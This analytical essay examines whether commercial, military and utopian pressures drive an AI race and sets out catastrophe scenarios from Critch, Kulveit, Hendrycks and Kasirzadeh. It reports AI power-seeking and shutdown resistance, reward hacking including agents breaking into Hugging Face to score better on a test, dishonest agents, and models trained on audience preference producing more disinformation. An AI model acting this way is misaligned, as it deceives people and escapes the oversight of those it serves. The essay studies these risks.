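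De Garis gives the Cosmists several arguments, but thinks two forces will help them even if they never argue their case. One is economic. Once millions of people earn their living from intelligent machines, the heads of those industries will become Cosmists out of self-interest and resist any limit. The other is military, and de Garis considers it stronger. Neither the United States nor China could let the other build smarter weapons, so both would protect their researchers from public opposition.

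In this account, a public backlash against household robots might slow or stop commercial research, but governments would respond by making military research more secret. Civilian researchers could move to weapons laboratories for protection. Researchers who became alarmed would resign, and those who stayed or replaced them would be more committed to building artilects. So each attempt to slow the work would leave it to people less willing to stop. De Garis thought only a mass political movement might block the work.

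De Garis was right to expect a vast AI industry and a rivalry between America and China. But he expected military research to spill over into commerce, whereas most of the money now comes from private investors. His catastrophe also involves malice. He allows that artilects might destroy people out of indifference, but he predicts a war in which Terrans and Cosmists deliberately kill one another by the billion.

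*The Gamble*, a recent Marxist essay by Krist WM, also lists company valuations, geopolitical rivalry and promises of a technological revolution together as the drivers of AI. In its example, a baker's new machine raises output from 100 loaves a day to 200. The baker can sell at the old price and keep the extra profit until rivals buy machines too, and any rivals that don't will go bankrupt. Krist WM argues that the state restrains this competition when it threatens the whole economy, but encourages it when trying to outdo other states. Even so, Krist WM cautions against reducing AI to a contest between great powers, and says the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors mainly because it made American companies look overvalued.

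### How one pressure feeds another

The best-documented connection is between national security and regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. The plan, published in 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers, discouraged state AI laws and sought faster purchasing by the defence department.

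This shows that companies use the argument and that the government adopted similar policies, but not that the argument changed anyone's mind. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, his main objection was that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model proved that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can hardly have been the reason.

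Private investment also gives armed forces technology they didn't pay to develop, as Hegseth's strategy acknowledges. Transformer reports that the defence department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some defence money also goes to private companies, such as the software company Palantir, which has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

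The effect of utopian promises is harder to measure. Grba (2025) argues that speculation about superintelligence influences what the industry does and says, and some of the leading companies were probably founded partly because of such hopes. Forecasts of enormous power can also attract money. Soon after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

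People can also use hope to justify risk. De Garis wrote that he was "terrified" of where his work might lead, but that religious awe at the prospect of building something godlike motivated him to continue. That hope was enough to motivate him without a competitor. Andreessen appeals to both hope and rivalry, arguing that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that AI's greatest risk is a Chinese victory. Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still conclude from the other that AI should not be slowed.

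### How talk can start a race

Companies say they can't stop because of their competitors and China, while military planners say they can't because of their adversaries. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people can behave as if they are in a race when their incentives don't require one. Whether the race is real matters when people use it to justify risking others' lives. Anyone who assumes that rivals will never stop has an excuse to hurry and not to seek an agreement.

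*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of having one. Such talk can encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. It can also start a race, if governments expand their programmes in response to each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race was already partly real, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They asked researchers to help find ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

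There is some evidence of this process. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have used the idea of an arms race to discard safety thresholds dating from the nuclear age, and that this endangers the national security they claim to protect.

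But after about nine years of American warnings, China's public plans don't show the expected response. Its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its AI policy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for such a project. So far, talk of a race to superintelligence has had a clearer effect on American policy than on Chinese policy.

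### Shared money and people

The three pressures would reasonably count as a single force if they drew on the same money and people, if each made the others harder to restrain, and if removing any one of them would sharply slow development.

The three pressures certainly involve some of the same people. Transformer links several of Trump's AI appointees to companies with an interest in the outcome. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells to the defence department. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Altman personally each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

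The Biden administration drew on a different network. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the research organisations RAND and CSET, which helped to shape the administration's thinking, and paid for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

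Both networks connected technology money to national security policy, but their members had different goals. Biden's advisers tried to keep advanced chips from China, partly because they thought AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks wanted as much of the world as possible to use American technology. These connections gave companies access to the government but didn't produce an agreed policy on how fast to develop AI.

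### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, and the American military came into open conflict over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

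After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security risk to the department's supply chain in March 2026 under two laws. Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in business. Its objections were partly about safety, since it argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and partly about fundamental rights.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly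 constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

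Commerce and military rivalry are presumably not a single force, since Anthropic refused the contract on the department's terms and kept its limits at a considerable cost. But the department also threatened it with lost business over a safety restriction, so military pressure made caution more expensive for a commercial developer. Other companies may conclude that such limits cost too much, particularly if they expect a competitor to accept the department's terms.

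The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how quickly Anthropic could develop it. Anthropic kept building more capable models, so its refusal is good evidence that a company can resist a military demand, but not that it would slow development.

### Chips for China

Selling chips to China brings in money for American companies but may strengthen America's main rival. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Anthropic wanted tighter controls.

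Everyone in this dispute claims to be helping America win, and most also have money at stake. Controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The goal of "winning the race" therefore doesn't determine a policy. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge observes that the Trump administration has supported Silicon Valley's leading companies but repeatedly reversed itself on restricting trade.

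The controls also deliberately slow one side of the supposed race, so national security can be a reason to slow a competitor even when it isn't a reason to slow down at home. If the controls work, they lengthen America's lead, which could give its developers more time for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. They could also encourage China to build its own chip industry and make its government more suspicious.

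### Chinese models in American companies

American companies also use Chinese AI models despite security objections. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that the models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best available, and because America had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

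Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives examples from the investigation. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. Both can run the models in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

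The committees compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions. In both cases, companies chose products on price and quality while the government worried about security, so commercial pressure worked against the military rivalry.

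The government's response may still speed up AI development. The committees want a national effort to build American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models. So American research helps Chinese developers, their cheap models attract American customers, and Congress responds by supporting more American models. Commercial and security pressures can conflict at each step and still lead to more AI development.

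### The same forecast, opposite conclusions

People who expect AI to become enormously powerful don't all want to build it quickly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups:

| Doctrine | Expected result of advanced AI | Likely attitude to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first to build superintelligence controls it and can overpower everyone else | Get there before any rival |
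| Extinction | People lose control of superintelligence, which probably kills them or permanently disempowers them | Don't build it until someone has solved alignment |
| Replacement | AI takes over many human tasks but leaves the basic economic and political order in place | Compete as with any other important technology |

Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how soon superintelligence could arrive and how powerful it would be. Both groups also tend to expect AI to automate AI research and speed up progress dramatically. They differ on whether the builders of superintelligence could control it. Someone who thinks they could has a reason to build it first, while someone who thinks they couldn't has a reason to stop everyone, including their own country. De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans disagree in much the same way about artilects, machines that both expect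 to be godlike. When he asked audiences whether humanity should build them despite the risk, each side usually got between 40 and 60 per cent.

Real people fit these categories less neatly. Amadori and colleagues use Amodei's hopeful essay as an example of the replacement doctrine, but also quote his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. Many people who expect dominance also take the risk of losing control seriously. The paper collects public statements rather than a representative sample, so it can't show how common each view is. Two of its four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

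Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat grand expectations as just another pressure to speed up. They inspire some of the strongest efforts both to build superintelligence and to prevent it. They can also cause conflict between countries. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that expects dominance might take extreme measures to stop others from developing advanced AI, while a country that expects only replacement might see those measures as unnecessary and provocative.

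### Taking one pressure away

No country has removed one of the three pressures without changing the others, but there have been partial tests. Anthropic lost military work from March 2026 because of the defence department's designation, yet its share sale that November raised about 400 times the value of its 2025 defence contract. A frontier developer can evidently grow without the Pentagon's business. This doesn't show how a developer would fare without the rivalry with China, which may protect the whole industry from stricter laws.

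Losing private investment would probably matter far more. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about 45 times what the defence department requested for AI in 2024. Congress could provide more, as it did for the Manhattan Project, but it would have to replace hundreds of billions of dollars and persuade voters to pay.

China offers a comparison for judging the role of utopian hope. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that he did not see the American story of a heroic arrival at AGI in most Chinese discussion. Chinese companies have nevertheless produced models good enough to win American customers. The comparison is imperfect because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have expressed ambitions to build AGI, and Chinese developers have learned from American companies founded partly on such hopes.

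The pressures therefore don't behave like a single force. Commercial competition could probably sustain rapid development without much help from the other two. Military rivalry matters most when it weakens rules that would restrain companies, though it can also lead governments to restrict them. The evidence for the individual couplings varies:

| Coupling | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
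| National security helps companies avoid regulation | Companies make the argument, and officials use it to defend looser rules | Stricter rules would have passed without it |
| Private investment equips armed forces | Contracts and official strategy depend on commercial models | Military demand makes companies develop frontier models much faster |
| Utopian promises raise capital | Believers funded some laboratories before they had products | Belief still accounts for much of the investment |
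| Utopian promises excuse risk | Some builders and investors say that the benefits justify continuing | A company has released a particular dangerous system for this reason |
| Everyone cites someone else as the reason to continue | Company policies and military strategy name rivals | They would stop if their rivals did |

The final conjecture would be the most useful one to test. Hassabis thought he would support a pause on that condition, but nobody has yet proposed one to him that the competitors have signed.

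## How a race could end in catastrophe without anyone intending it

Researchers have described three main ways a skipped test or a rushed release could lead, without malice, to a million deaths or a permanent loss of human control. A hurried developer could release a misaligned AI system that nobody can stop. Companies and governments could hand over so many decisions to machines that people lose control without any single decisive event. Or smaller failures could pile up until society can't recover from the next shock.

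### A dangerous system released in haste

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the best-known version of this argument. As in the paperclip example, an AI system could seek power because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. It could gain power by being far more capable than people, or through numbers, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand it power, for example by letting AI control an army's drones. If the system's aims then conflicted with what people need, the result could be catastrophic.

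Competition helps explain why anyone would release such a system, because rivals may move too fast to pay enough attention to safety. But Bales and colleagues give two other reasons that don't involve competition. Some people may not take the danger seriously, and a system may seem safe during development and become dangerous only once in use.

The system must also have acquired the wrong aims, which can happen in at least two ways when it learns from rewards. Developers may reward the wrong thing. An AI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Or the system may learn a habit that works only in training. An AI that had learned to collect shields against monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Competition caused neither mistake. OpenAI's agents behaved much like the boat-racing AI, with far more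 serious results, when they broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test.

Hurried testing can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten advanced systems would cause a catastrophe if released, and that careful testing misses a tenth of these dangerous systems while hurried testing misses half. A careful developer then has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system, and a hurried one has a 5 per cent chance. Haste adds risk only if some systems are dangerous and more careful testing would catch more of them.

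One objection is that a catastrophe would be terrible for business, so even a company that cares only about profit should invest in safety. Bales and colleagues reply that good intentions may not be enough if developers can't foresee how a system will misbehave. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that the danger exists, arguing that a system with the kind of general intelligence that could threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues respond that plenty of intelligent people have threatened millions of others without doing so.

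Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, thinks developers can build very capable AI that has no goals of its own in the relevant sense. But the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are more useful for complicated tasks. If so, a company that avoided them would risk losing customers to competitors.

Competition can make this kind of catastrophe more likely, but it isn't enough to cause one. The developer must also fail to solve a technical problem, and everyone else must then fail to contain the system. A developer without rivals could also fail to solve that problem.

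### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story, the "production web", begins with ordinary business software and ends with human extinction:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language with planning, and technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle disputes, so they leave most of their work to it.
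2. The software spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that automate less begin to fall behind, which pushes them to automate too.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading with one another, and eventually need nothing from companies outside their network. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
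4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Banks run by people are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have helped them understand what the companies are doing.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.
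6. People realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with their long-term survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out.

Critch also varies the story. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to loosen their rules too or lose influence, and shutting the companies down would mean civil war.

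All the versions end the same way because the pressure to produce doesn't depend on who takes each step. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing one company's mind may therefore achieve little. Critch wants developers to build AI systems that care about human survival, but also wants governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure.

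Competition is almost enough to explain the early stages, since a company that can save money by automating will do so and its rivals will copy it. The later stages are harder to explain, because by then the companies harm even their owners.

### Whether the owners would lose control

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's essay that competition may force companies to produce a great deal, but it doesn't determine who benefits. He argued that an AI serving a company's shareholders would also automate the company, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want food and oxygen, and their machines would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories.

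Christiano also thought that caring for people would cost too little to determine who wins the competition. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the percentage of income reinvested, the fall is only about 31 per cent. Either way, the group would be thousands of times richer than when it started.

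Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards can't reach an agreement. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. A system that gets each decision right 99.99 per cent of the time is almost certain to make at least one mistake in a million independent decisions.

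Christiano answered that a system that satisfies its owners day to day while drifting from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. So he and Critch disagreed less about what would go wrong than about how to prevent it. Christiano thought the easiest remedy was better technical work on making an AI serve its user. Critch expected companies to do much of that work for their own reasons, and wanted more researchers to study how companies and countries could reach agreements.

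Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that the United States, its allies and China controlled much of the world economy and were few enough to bargain with one another, and that even moderately honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die. But he agreed that competition was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch's personal estimate, which was not based on a model, was that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures.

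Christiano's objection seems right about the final stage of the scenario. The production web leads to extinction only if machines fail their owners and governments fail to intervene. Critch's reply explains how competition could lead boards to accept flawed machines, but an AI that reliably served its owners would still stop the process before everyone died.

### People who own nothing

An AI that serves shareholders doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. People who own no shares and can no longer sell their labour would have to rely on taxes, charity or political power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that these people could lose political power too.

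Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them to work and pay taxes. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to keep representing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments depend more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing their people. AI could also give states more influence over culture and make it harder for citizens to organise. As people lost influence over the economy, they would find it harder to defend their influence over politics, and vice versa. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. They think disempowerment would be permanent and could lead to extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well.

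A simpler version appears in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. In its scenario, AI takes over people's jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The paper concludes that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

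Meeting those needs might cost little. If automation made the economy ten times larger, a tax of 10 per cent would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. It would be difficult to get a government to collect the tax and spend it on people it no longer needed. Competition could make this harder, because companies might move to countries with lower taxes, as they do in one version of Critch's story.

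*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to this argument because handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, it argues, and a well-aligned AI might give them more control over what happens to them. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they appeared, since a slow loss of influence should leave more time to react than a coup or sudden takeover. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Another commenter, on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this problem.

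Defenders reply that most AI systems will serve companies and governments, whose interests match those of ordinary people less closely than they appear to. An AI that obeyed a government might refuse to help citizens organise against it. This is a good answer to the claim that technical alignment solves everything, but a weaker one to the suggestion that voters could act while they still had power, particularly in democracies.

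Jedlička (2026) makes that last objection more forcefully in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues leave out almost everything that might slow the process down, such as protest, strikes and differences between countries. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI use. The European Union's stronger protection for workers might soften the effects there, while China's government could restrict AI if it threatened the party's control. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

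The precedents don't all help Jedlička's case, since the Luddites failed to stop the machines. But factory owners still needed workers, who later won higher wages and the vote. If employers no longer needed workers at all, a strike would lose most of its force. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

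Even if every machine did what its owner wanted, people could still lose control if governments failed to share the gains or protect political rights. Competition comes closer to being sufficient for this outcome than for a catastrophe in which a developer releases a misaligned system. The governments' failure would be political, though competition between countries could help cause it. For disempowerment to lead to mass death, someone would also have to let people starve in a world of great plenty.

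### Competition as natural selection

Boards and governments might also lose control because competition gradually changes which AI systems they use. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three conditions for evolution by natural selection: systems differ from one another, new systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some features make a system more likely to spread.

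Suppose two companies sell AI agents that negotiate contracts. One agent always admits the weaknesses in its client's position, while the other hides them when it can get away with it and wins slightly better terms. Customers prefer the second agent, its developer earns more, and other developers copy its methods. Dishonesty can spread this way even if nobody wants a dishonest agent. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because they do things that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have feelings or any wish to survive.

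Developers choose which systems to build, so the process can resemble dog breeding more than natural selection, and breeders have produced many friendly dogs. Hendrycks answers that competition limits this choice, because a developer who selects for honesty may lose customers to one who selects for results. Evolution has also produced much cooperation, but animals and people often cooperate because each has something to offer the other, and people may have little to offer machines that can do everything better.

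It is unclear how fast dishonest agents would displace honest ones. Christiano's point about reinvestment also applies here. If honest agents were only slightly less profitable, they would lose ground slowly, which would leave time for laws and customers to counteract the advantage of dishonesty. If dishonest agents were much more profitable and hard to catch, they could spread before anyone responded.

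### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small version of this process with two fairly small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one.

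El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think. For each task, they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o, a different AI model, judged whether each message was harmful or misleading.

The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

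| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation. It refers to Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of social media posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

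The training also made the models more persuasive, at least on some tasks. Simulated users preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts to the original model's about 57.5 per cent of the time. Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But lying evidently didn't always help, since Qwen misrepresented products more often after training and its sales pitches still won only 50.5 per cent of the time.

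When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, income and similar facts, the results were more mixed. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Disinformation in campaigns didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. Populism is a debatable sign of misalignment, since many human candidates are sincere populists.

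The experiment is decent evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful without anyone asking for lies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition. Every trained model learned from an audience's choices between two of its own messages, so El and Zou can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of seeking approval. A monopolist that trained its model to sell more products might get the same result. The simulated audience also couldn't check the facts, whereas real customers can return a watch case that was falsely described as silicone.

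These lies were far from catastrophic, but they matter to the larger argument because commercial training worsened a problem that the developer could have measured and penalised. Whether companies do so depends partly on what it costs them and what the law requires. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's safeguards blocked the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

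### A future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi applies selection to whole societies and calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad.

His main precedent is farming. A given area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this outcome. The case shows that competition can change how nearly everyone lives without anyone planning it. It isn't a precedent for extinction, since farming allowed the human population to grow enormously.

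In one of Assadi's scenarios, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves do most of the world's work. Those that work hardest spread fastest, and over many generations the population loses any trait that doesn't help it compete. Following Bostrom, Assadi suggests that consciousness could be one of the traits lost. If competition changes what the decision-makers value, they may no longer want to end the competition by the time they are able to.

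Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single authority could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to become universal.
- **Strong coordination.** Independent groups could agree on limits and enforce them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority.
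- **Defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and survive. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands from farming societies in this way.

AI might help with all of these. For example, countries could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. They would have to trust the software, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. The winner wrote a program for nuclear inspections that looked harmless but would identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

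Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these probabilities is, for illustration, 70 per cent, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the minimum would be 12.5 per cent, and at 90 per cent, 73 per cent. For the minimum to fall below 5 per cent with three equal figures, each would have to be below about 37 per cent. Assadi's point is that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be quite confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

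The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. The result is a minimum because meeting a condition only makes such a future avoidable. A world government, for instance, might still allow harmful competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. If there were a 10 per cent chance of either happening first, the 34 per cent would fall to 31 per cent.

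The assumption of certainty is open to doubt. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at a disadvantage, yet they have survived without meeting any of the conditions on a global scale. Assadi replies that their freedom to do this may be temporary. Rapid technological change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, and if it slowed, competition would have longer to eliminate the disadvantageous ones, though that might take centuries.

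The 34 per cent also isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because an unchosen future could be pleasant, or at least tolerable. It would be a catastrophe only if people died on a vast scale or permanently lost control. Competition could therefore be enough to produce a future that nobody chose if political coordination also failed, but showing that this future would be disastrous requires a further argument.

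### Failures that accumulate

Society could also break down before people had handed over control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

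Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2035. AI-generated fakes have made it almost impossible to tell what is real, and mass surveillance has destroyed much of the public's trust in governments and the media. Criminals can break into the many household devices connected to the internet, and automated trading makes financial markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

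Connected systems can fail together, and the damage could be much greater than the total from separate failures. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a power company each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. If they all rely on the same AI model and a flaw in that model causes every failure, the chance is 10 per cent, a hundred times higher. Competition encourages this kind of dependence when one supplier is cheaper or better than the rest. Spare capacity and independent backups cost money, and much of the benefit goes to other people, so companies will tend to buy too little of both.

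Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but it is poor evidence for an unrecoverable collapse. Governments kept food and electricity flowing in most places, and the world economy began to recover while the virus was still circulating. Jedlička's complaint about missing counter-forces also applies here, since nearly all of Kasirzadeh's feedback loops make matters worse. One such counter-force might be a government requiring power companies to install independent backups after a serious blackout.

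She also accepts that the hypothesis needs more research to support it, and proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact. Until someone builds and tests these, her view that gradual collapse is at least as likely as a sudden catastrophe has little basis. A death toll in the millions is much easier to imagine than extinction. A months-long blackout across several continents could kill that many by disrupting water, food and medical supplies, and the survivors could still rebuild.

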